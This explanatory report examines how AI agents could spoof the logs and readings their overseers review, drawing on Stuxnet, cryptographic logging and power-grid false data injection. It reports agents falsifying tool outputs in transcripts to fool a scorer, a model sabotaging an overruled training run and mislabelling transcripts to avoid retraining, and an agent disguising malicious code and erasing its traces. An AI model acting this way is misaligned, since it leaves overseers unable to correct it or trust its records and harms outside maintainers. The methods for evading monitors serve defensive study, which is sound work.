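# Detecting spoofed observations when AI agents can shape what their overseers see

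## What does it mean for an AI agent to shape what its overseers see?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out these tool calls and usually keeps the log. Companies give agents jobs that last for hours, so the people responsible seldom watch the work happen. Afterwards they review logs, test results, sensor readings and the agent's own summary, or have another program or model do it. The overseer is the person, program or model that does this review. An observation is anything the overseer reviews, and the record is the stored account of the run.

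Oversight can only be as good as the observations it relies on. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research partners, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a target for attackers. One requirement they list is "epistemic access", meaning that overseers must know enough about a system to notice when it fails. They mostly consider attacks by criminals and hostile governments, but add that a capable agent, once someone has compromised it, might try to evade oversight on its own account. An agent would be unusually well placed to try, since it often has write access to the machine that produces the evidence. According to the AI safety group Redwood Research, agents in one 2026 hacking incident spoofed small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated.

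### From the event to the overseer

Suppose an agent maintains a web server for a small company. Each night it installs security updates, backs up the customer database to a second disk, and leaves a report for an engineer, who reads it at nine. One night the second disk fills up and the backup stops halfway.

The backup program prints an error message, "no space left on device". The harness passes the message to the model and copies it into the record. A separate monitoring program measures the free space on the disk every minute. In the morning the engineer opens the agent's report, perhaps the record behind it, and perhaps a dashboard with the disk readings.

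An agent with administrator rights can interfere anywhere along this path. It can replace the backup program with a script that prints "backup complete" whether or not the backup succeeded, or change the disk monitor's settings. Either change makes the observation wrong from the start. If the agent has write access to the log, it can edit the log after the harness has written it. It can also leave the log alone and write a misleading summary, counting on the engineer not to read further. Finally, it can alter the disk itself, which is a different kind of problem.

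How exposed the record is depends largely on the harness, the software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three keep a log that accepts new entries but no deletions, but the harness writes that log too. Whoever controls the harness therefore controls the record, and an agent running on the same machine may be able to gain that control.

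### Omission, rewriting, fabrication, replay, and staging

Spoofing means making an observation show something other than what happened. Dai and colleagues divide false records into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. Control engineers worry about one more kind, replay, in which an attacker presents old genuine readings as current ones. On the night of the failed backup the four would look like this:

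| Kind of spoofing | What the agent does | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Deletes the error message from the log | A quiet night |
| Rewriting | Changes "no space left on device" to "backup complete" | A successful backup |
| Fabrication | Adds an entry for a trial restore that never ran | A backup that has passed a trial |
| Replay | Pastes in Tuesday's real backup output under tonight's date | A successful backup with realistic sizes and timings |

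Omission is hard to detect because it leaves nothing to examine. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a measure of how much of a run the record covers cannot, by itself, distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. In their example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent tries again with different wording, and a human approves the second attempt. If the record contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

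Omissions also happen without deceit. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found records with missing tool calls, for this or one related reason, in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software. A test for missing entries will therefore catch bugs as well as deliberate omissions, and someone still has to work out what caused each one.

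A replayed reading came from the real system, so it has realistic noise and a plausible value, which an invented reading may lack. Only its date is wrong, so checks that test just whether a reading looks normal will let it through.

In staging, the agent changes what the overseer measures, and the reading stays accurate. The agent could delete three months of old backups, and the disk monitor would correctly report plenty of free space. It could point the backup program at an empty folder, and the program would correctly report that it had finished. The engineer draws a false conclusion from accurate readings, so verifying the readings cannot fix the problem alone.

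### Control loops, and what Stuxnet did to one

Operators of power stations and chemical plants faced false readings long before AI agents existed. Their equipment is built around the control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the loop's parts as sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves and motors, and the communication between them.

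Suppose a tank of water has to stay at 60 degrees. The tank is the plant, which is what engineers call the physical process they want to control. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the water's temperature. A controller compares the reading with the target of 60 and sends a command to a heater (the actuator). The water warms or cools, the thermometer sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Human operators follow the process on screens in a control room, so they also depend on what the thermometer and the controller send them.

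Stuxnet, the founding case of an attack on such readings, was malware for sabotaging the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructs it from the code and from footage of the plant. Natanz enriched uranium gas in fragile, fast-spinning centrifuges, in groups of 164. They failed so often that Iran had built a protection system to shut off failing machines and vent the excess gas pressure that resulted. An early version of Stuxnet, which someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007, took over the industrial controllers that ran this protection system. It placed itself between the electrical signals and the plant's own control program, and most of the time it simply passed the signals along. When conditions were right, it attacked:

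1. It recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, describe 21 snapshots taken one second apart.
2. It fed the recording to the plant's control program in a constant loop, so that the operators' screens and the automatic alarms received normal values.
3. It closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out, and the pressure rose.

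Langner also thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices meant to vent the gas would register any pressure as normal. If so, Stuxnet combined replay to the control room with rewriting at the sensor.

Langner's analysis shows that there were two attacks, and only the early overpressure attack used the recording. The later one, from 2009, drove the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute and recorded nothing. It suspended the plant's control code, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen that read them would have kept showing the normal speed. Accounts often merge the two attacks, with the recording playing while centrifuges broke apart from spinning too fast. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), one of the main papers on defending against such attacks,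 describes them this way.

On Langner's reading, the overpressure attack was probably meant to wear the rotors out early without giving the operation away, since the code watched the centrifuges closely and stopped before a catastrophe. How well it worked isn't publicly known, and McDonald and colleagues call the early version's success unclear. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 and considers Stuxnet a possible cause, but Langner warns that the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could have had a different cause. The method is much better established than the damage. It exploited the fact that a pressure reading contains nothing to show when it was taken.

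### Hashes, message authentication codes and nonces

Most proposals for protecting agents' records start from standard computer security tools for checking that a message is new and unaltered.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing Tuesday's entry invalidates the chain from that point on. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an agent can hide the edit by recomputing the rest of the chain, unless someone else has kept a copy of the latest hash.

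A message authentication code removes that weakness. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry defines it as a cryptographic checksum that uses a secret key to detect both accidental and intentional changes. An agent without the key can edit the log but cannot produce a valid code for the edited version. Digital signatures also let a third party check the log without holding the secret key. Nian and colleagues rank records on a scale from unprotected to append-only, hash-chained, and finally signed. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

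All of this protects a record only after it has been written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this limit with aider, a coding agent. They gave it a hash chain over its own record and made it write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the record after it was written.

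To detect replayed answers, a checker can use a nonce, a fresh value that it picks and the other side must send back. NIST's *nonce* entry gives the usual purpose as guaranteeing "live data rather than replayed data". Suppose the engineer's computer sends the server a random number this morning and asks for the free disk space. The server must return the reading and the number together under one signature. An attacker can't pass off Tuesday's signed answer as current, because it doesn't contain this morning's number.

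A nonce only shows that the signature is recent, though. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document on how a computer can prove its state to another computer, notes that a device may have produced the values long before it signed them. A disk reading signed today could be from last week. For this reason, the document calls for isolating the part of a machine that does the measuring from the part that it measures. If the agent can feed old readings to the signing program, the program will sign them along with the fresh nonce.

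Satchidanandan and Kumar's technique for physical plants avoids this problem by sending the challenge through the plant itself. The actuators add small, secret, random changes to their commands, and the sensor readings have to show the effect.

### False alarms and misses

Checking a nonce is simple because the returned number either matches or it doesn't. A physical plant is noisy, so genuine readings reflect a secret change only approximately, and the checker needs a statistical test. The test scores how badly the readings fit what a genuine sensor would send, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can flag genuine readings (a false alarm) or pass spoofed ones (a miss). With the same test and data, lowering the threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

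Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models could detect altered records. The models saw 115 genuine records and 115 copies with one careful alteration each. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the genuine records. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the genuine records.

When spoofing is rare, even a 5% false alarm rate makes most alarms false. Suppose that agents alter one record in a hundred and that a reader with Claude's rates goes through 10,000 records. It flags 49 of the 100 altered records and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about nine alarms in ten are false. An engineer who investigates every alarm will probably soon stop. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* likewise concludes that, under reasonable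 assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

### Can an AI's overseer test whether observations are live?

A plant operator can therefore test whether readings are live by secretly disturbing the plant and checking that the readings respond. Can the engineer who oversees the server agent do the same?

One reason for doubt is that the server's observations are mostly text. The 2025 Schneier on Security essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, takes its title from a military model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). It contrasts agents with fighter pilots, whose radar returns had to obey physical law. "Semantic observations have no physics," they write, and text can contain any claim. This slightly overstates the problem for the server, because a real backup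 takes time, fills a disk and sends traffic that other machines can measure. But a false log line can go unnoticed unless someone compares it with those measurements.

The larger difficulty is that the agent controls more than a malicious sensor does. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's analysis, the malicious sensor only misreports what it measures, while honest actuators inject the secret signal and run the test. The server agent issues the commands, reads the results and writes the report, so it is closer to Stuxnet, which sat inside the controller, than to a malicious sensor. If the engineer's secret disturbance has to pass through the agent, the agent can look for it, respond to it correctly, and falsify everything else.

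## Have AI agents already tampered with the records used to check them?

AI agents have tampered with such records at least once. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI altered the records of their own runs to show false results during a routine test of hacking skill that nobody had designed to provoke dishonesty. The alterations that investigators found were all small trials of the technique, and there is no sign that they fooled anyone. Other evidence from the same summer includes an agent that covered its tracks on a public website and simulations in which researchers gave models a reason to falsify something.

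### The OpenAI agents and their transcripts

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Many of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

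About 1,200 AI agents that weren't supposed to communicate with each other found a way to leave messages on a shared internal server, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, including the model's written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

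The agents were interested in their transcripts because they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read each one and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they spent days on ways to get past the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

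On a narrow reading, at least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, laxer estimates, which also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, were around 50%. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain spoofed tool calls. On 9 July agents could add false text to a command's real output, and by 11 July they could suppress the real output and make the transcript show one command while another ran. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the result "SPOOFTEST".

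The result was already false when the system recorded it in the transcript, so a hash chain would have missed it, as in Dai and colleagues' test. The agents' preparation revealed the spoofing, because the transcript recorded the steps needed to set it up. After that point, an agent could hide what it was doing quite flexibly.

The agents were much less successful at changing existing records. Many had already seen their calculated flag, which they called being "poisoned", and wanted to remove the evidence. Some deleted log files within their reach, though they noted in their reasoning that a scorer would probably use a different copy. They were right, and the deletions did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read. Others hoped to trigger a crash that would wipe the latest part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues found no successful edits or erasures up to 13 July, where their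 investigation stopped.

In every case of transcript tampering that the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning indicated that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents did not try to disguise this reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. The evidence about motive is therefore unusually good for an incident of this kind, but it depends on the agents having written down their intentions.

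OpenAI agrees with Wijk and colleagues about the motive and found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Their accounts of the effects are harder to reconcile. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The accounts could both be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered a log after the system stored it, or if its graders and monitors use a separate log. Neither report settles the question, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

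### A cover-up on GitHub

Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. It had set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access open and the developers' cyber safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

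In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer for approval. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report, in which a second account run by the agent vouches for the code. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, the comment should appear a few minutes later so that it would look independent. The agent also left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the submission had already been approved.

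This agent tried to mislead an outside maintainer by rewriting the public history of a code submission. The maintainer rejected the code. The OpenAI agents apparently did not try to mislead anyone by rewriting their transcripts. But AISI found no attempt by this agent to attack AISI's own systems, and its staff could work out what had happened from the transcripts. They reviewed more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record.

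The Record also reports AISI's view that the OpenAI incident involved no deception directed at humans. That view now needs a small qualification, because Wijk and colleagues, who published about three weeks later, describe an agent that submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics".

It is unclear how much of the situation the Mythos 5 agent believed was real. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI calls its own analysis of this point mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in a test, its cover-up is weaker evidence that it would deceive people it knew to be real. Errors in some prompts also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although in other runs agents overstepped even when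 they had the instructions they needed. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains the attack better than it explains the edits after the accusation, unless concealment counts as part of hacking.

AISI discovered all this on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so an agent that didn't use Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. In August AISI was still working out the scope of an independent review by METR, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)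 quotes Anthropic as saying it was conducting its own investigation.

### What had changed since June

Both incidents look more serious when compared with what METR knew shortly before. As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

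The list isn't a random sample. METR took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 21 come from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, so the list partly reflects which company publishes most. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice.

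By the end of August there was still no confirmed case of an agent erasing its transcript, but 96 transcripts had contained false results from the moment the system wrote them. That weakens METR's reassurance, because routine monitoring mostly means reading transcripts, and a monitor has no particular reason to doubt a false tool output. At OpenAI, a careful reader could still find the preparations and the agent's reasoning earlier in the same transcript.

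### Altered records in simulated workplaces

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tested how readily models falsify things when a situation invites it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional workplaces, let models act in them as agents, and refined the scenarios until they found failures. None of what follows happened to a real company.

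In one scenario, the agent works at an AI lab and has objected to a planned training run, which it believes will remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. Its managers overrule it. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the planned change ineffective. The run finished normally, and both the logs and the agent's summary recorded a success. The logs were accurate as far as they went, because the run had finished, so this is closer to staging than to forging a log. The agent admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs.

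Another scenario has a user who wants the records changed. The founder of a failing startup asks the agent on his laptop to tidy up a spreadsheet by removing a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced the line with a bland one about reserves, though it later refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. Twelve models went through both scenarios, 20 times each:

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the training run | Altered company records in the fraud scenario |
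|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are largely unrelated. DeepSeek V4 altered the founder's records every time but never secretly sabotaged the training run. A model that falsifies a spreadsheet for its user is being too obedient, and fixing that won't necessarily help with a model that deceives its user for reasons of its own. Secret sabotage, shown in the left-hand column, matters more for overseeing agents, and nearly all of it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the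 work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion doesn't obviously explain the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on 20 runs, particularly since they tuned the scenarios against some models more than others.

Their remaining experiment on records tested models as overseers. Developers often have one model grade another's transcripts, and people then rely on those grades as records. The researchers gave models 18 transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the agent had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that transcripts marked as non-compliant would be used to train away the behaviour they showed, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said this about transcripts marked as compliant instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. Adding a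 stricter definition of compliance to the first prompt reduced the rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give either label.

Models from other companies mislabelled transcripts far less often, between about 1% and 14% of the time in the original condition. But the transcripts all involved refusals by a Claude model over AI welfare or surveillance, and Claude models may be especially inclined to take sides on those subjects. Other models might mislabel more often on different subjects.

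### How often does it happen?

The 7% from the OpenAI incident is a share of the agents that investigators examined, all of which had used the message board where instructions for spoofing were circulating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if only 20,000 ran, 96 is less than half a percent of them, though nobody has reported a similar search of the rest. The agents also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym, but it gives no such figure for falsified tool outputs, so there is no usable estimate for ordinary commercial use.

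Any count also leaves out tampering that nobody detected. Each of these cases was discovered through something the agent had left alone or couldn't reach, such as its own reasoning or AISI's network monitor. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, though it had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Its search for spoofed tool calls missed the spoofing by the agent that had founded the main message board, and its account of the "isolated diagnostics" episode did not make clear that the submission was malicious. The investigators noticed no outright lies in its work but say they might have missed some.

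The investigators argue that nothing much worse lay hidden, because they would expect to see attempts of middling quality between the crude trials they found and tampering that removes all trace of itself. This is fairly persuasive for the days they studied, because the agents developed their methods in the open and announced each advance to hundreds of others. It would be less persuasive for an agent that worked alone. The argument also doesn't cover the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure, including the cluster that hosted the message board. The investigators had no transcripts from that break-in, and OpenAI made their copy of the message board on 20 July, the day after the break-in.

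## Why do ordinary consistency checks miss false readings in power grids and plants?

The obvious way to catch a false reading is to compare it with other readings, and power engineers have worked on this since at least 1970. A grid has more meters than it needs, and physical laws tie their readings together, so a broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the rest. An attacker can avoid this inconsistency by calculating false readings that fit together or by replaying old ones.

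### How a grid checks its meters

In power engineering, a bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. A control centre needs to know the voltage angle at every bus, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a chosen reference bus. Power flows along a line roughly in proportion to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Once the staff know the angles, they can work out every flow and plan for the loss of a line or a generator. They infer the angles from power meters, a calculation that engineers call state estimation. The simplest version uses a linear model:

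z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n unknown angles, z lists the m meter readings, and e is the meters' random error. H is a table of numbers, with one row per meter, that encodes which lines connect which buses and how easily they carry power. The centre's software computes the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual readings. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

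Engineers choose the threshold based on the false alarm rate they will accept. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, the squared length of the residual (in units of the typical error) follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. They can then look up the value that this squared length exceeds, say, 5% of the time when no one has tampered with the readings.

A grid of three buses in a triangle shows the weakness. One bus is the reference, with angle zero, and buses 1 and 2 have true angles of 1.0 and 0.4. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to the reference, meter 2 the flow from bus 2 to the reference, and meter 3 the flow from bus 1 to bus 2. In convenient units, the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so without random error the meters read 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. Because there are three readings and two unknowns, the software can check only that the third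 reading equals the first minus the second.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimated angles | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.4 | 0 |
| Raises meter 1 by 0.2 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.13, 0.47 | 0.115 |
| Raises meters 1 and 3 by 0.2 each | 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.4 | 0 |

Falsifying meter 1 alone breaks the rule, since 1.2 minus 0.4 isn't 0.6. The estimate spreads the mismatch evenly, so each meter's reading is about 0.067 away from its predicted value. The software can detect that something is wrong but not which meter is wrong. Noise in real meters can also hide the mismatch. If the typical meter error is 0.05, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects this attack about 64% of the time, and one with a 1% rate about 39% of the time.

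Falsifying meters 1 and 3 together leaves no mismatch. The readings are exactly what honest meters would show if the first angle were 1.2.

### False data injection

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on any grid that uses this kind of check. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c, a list of errors with one entry per angle. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

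(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the residual the centre would have seen anyway. The alarm therefore goes off exactly as often as it would with honest readings. Nothing in the algebra limits the size of c. In some of their simulations, Liu and colleagues set the false values at 100 times the true estimates, which an operator would presumably notice even though the residual test can't.

They tried the attack on five standard grid models from the engineering association IEEE. The four smaller ones represent parts of an American utility's network in the early 1960s.

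| Grid model | Meters | Unknown angles | Meters needed if the attacker can choose them | Meters that always suffice, whichever they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 27 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 14-bus | 54 | 13 | 4 | 42 |
| 30-bus | 112 | 29 | 4 | 84 |
| 118-bus | 490 | 117 | 4 | 374 |
| 300-bus | 1,122 | 299 | 4 | 824 |

Four meters are enough in every model because the number an attacker has to adjust depends on the wiring around one bus and hardly at all on the size of the grid. These models have one meter at each bus and one at each end of every line. To fake the angle of a bus connected to a single line, the attacker has to adjust the meters at that bus and its neighbour and the two on the line. For a bus with three lines, the attacker has to adjust ten. This fits the simulations, in which the median number of meters needed to change one chosen angle and nothing else was ten or fewer in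 every model.

The last column follows from a theorem in the same paper, which shows that an attacker who controls at least m − n + 1 meters can always construct an undetectable error. Attackers who control fewer meters and can't choose which ones may fail. With a random 30% of the meters, they succeeded about 60% of the time in the 300-bus model but only about 10% in the 118-bus model.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version of the paper under the same title, are fairly cautious about how practical the attack is. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes equipment out of service, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may spot something odd that the software misses. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, where the true equations are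 nonlinear, and this may limit the damage.

However, the 2011 version adds a generalised attack that hides a small mismatch within the error the threshold already tolerates, so an attacker with too few meters for a perfect fit can still introduce a limited error. Computation isn't an obstacle either, since finding the four meters in the 300-bus model took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC. A grid's protection against this attack therefore depends on keeping H secret and keeping attackers away from the meters.

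### Protecting some of the meters

A power company could secure a few meters so that nobody can falsify them. In the triangle, securing meters 1 and 2 would be enough. Their readings determine both angles, so any shift in the estimate would have to show up in a reading the attacker can't change. Securing only meter 1 isn't enough, because the attacker can then falsify meters 2 and 3 to shift the second angle.

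In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010), Bobba and colleagues proved that protecting a set of basic measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. This is a minimal set from which the centre could estimate every unknown, and it has as many meters as there are unknowns. In the 300-bus model, that is 299 of the 1,122 meters, or about 27%. If only 298 are protected, the attacker still has 824, which by Liu and colleagues' theorem is always enough for an undetected attack. Bobba and colleagues also consider verifying some of the angles independently, which reduces what the attacker can shift unnoticed.

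Kim and Poor, in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011), also found that protecting a small subset of measurements can defend a grid. Choosing the subset is a hard combinatorial problem at the scale of real grids, so they propose a fast approximate method. Protection is probably the most dependable passive defence, since it puts part of the evidence out of the attacker's control, but it has to cover the whole path from the meter to the estimator.

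### Why recovery needs an honest majority

Suppose the company can't guarantee that any particular sensor is free of tampering, but is confident that most are. It might then try to infer the true state despite the false readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when this is possible. It considers a plant that has p sensors and a state that changes over time according to a known rule. The attacker controls up to q of the sensors and can make them report anything.

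Ten thermometers in one tank give the intuition. If five report 60 degrees and five report 70, no calculation can tell which five are lying. The general argument is the same. Take any two possible states of the plant, and count the sensors that would ever read differently between them during the period of observation. If there are only 2q such sensors, the attacker can take over half of them and make the two states look alike. Either the first half is lying and one state is true, or the second half is lying and the other is. Recovery is therefore possible exactly when, for every nonzero difference z between two states,

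|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

where A moves the state forward one step, C turns the state into readings, T is the number of steps, and supp picks out the sensors whose reading isn't zero. Since there are only p sensors, q must always be less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach this ceiling, given as many time steps as the state has variables.

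The theorem assumes that the operator knows A and C exactly, that there is no random noise, and that the attacker corrupts the same set of sensors throughout. The optimal method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A faster substitute is guaranteed to work only under a stricter condition.

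"Almost all" also refers to systems with randomly chosen numbers, and power grids are far from random. In a single snapshot of the 300-bus model, two states that differ only at a bus connected by a single line produce different readings at just four meters. By Fawzi and colleagues' condition, the centre can be sure of correcting at most one false meter, whereas the maximum for 1,122 meters would be 560. In the triangle, the centre can in principle detect any single false meter but can't correct it. Taking readings over time can help. If the two angles evolved by a known linear rule, then for almost any such rule the same three meters would be enough to identify one false meter.

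Attackers may also tamper with the commands sent to the plant. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the state in that case. These conditions, too, assume a limit on how many commands and readings the attacker controls. None of these results help if the attacker controls every sensor.

### Replay

The grid check tests each set of readings on its own. Control systems in plants usually also check how readings change over time. The standard tool is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the plant's state. It predicts the next reading from the current estimate and the latest command, then uses the actual reading to correct the estimate. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is called the residual, and a chi-squared test raises an alarm if recent residuals are too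 large.

*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) extended false data injection to plants of this kind. The attacker controls some of the sensors and must design the false readings carefully to avoid setting off the alarm. Replay, the method that Stuxnet used, takes much less skill. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) points out that a replay attacker doesn't need advanced knowledge of the plant or the ability to decrypt messages. However, the attacker does need access to all the sensors.

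An attacker can replay old sensor readings while sending the plant harmful commands. In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) compare this to intruders playing back old footage on a security camera. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018) note in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* that old and current readings have exactly the same statistics once the plant has settled into a steady routine. A test of the readings alone therefore can't tell them apart.

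A Kalman filter can also miss a replayed recording, even though its predictions depend on the controller's current commands and the recorded readings reflect old ones. The controller chooses its commands from the filter's estimate, and the filter gets its estimate from the readings. When old readings are replayed, the estimate drifts towards what it was on the day of the recording, and the commands follow. Soon the controller is issuing the old commands again, and the old readings match them.

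Whether this happens depends on one matrix:

(A + BL)(I − KC)

A and C are as before, and B describes how commands affect the plant. L is the rule the controller uses to turn estimates into commands, K determines how strongly the filter corrects its estimate after each reading, and I is the identity matrix. At the start of the replay, the filter's current prediction differs from its prediction at the same point in the recording. Each time step multiplies this difference by the matrix. If the matrix is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication shrinks any difference to nothing, the residuals settle to those of the recorded period, which were normal, so the chi-squared test is useless against replay. If the matrix is unstable, the difference keeps growing, and any replay that lasts long enough sets off the alarm. Mo and Sinopoli found that only systems with a stable matrix are vulnerable.

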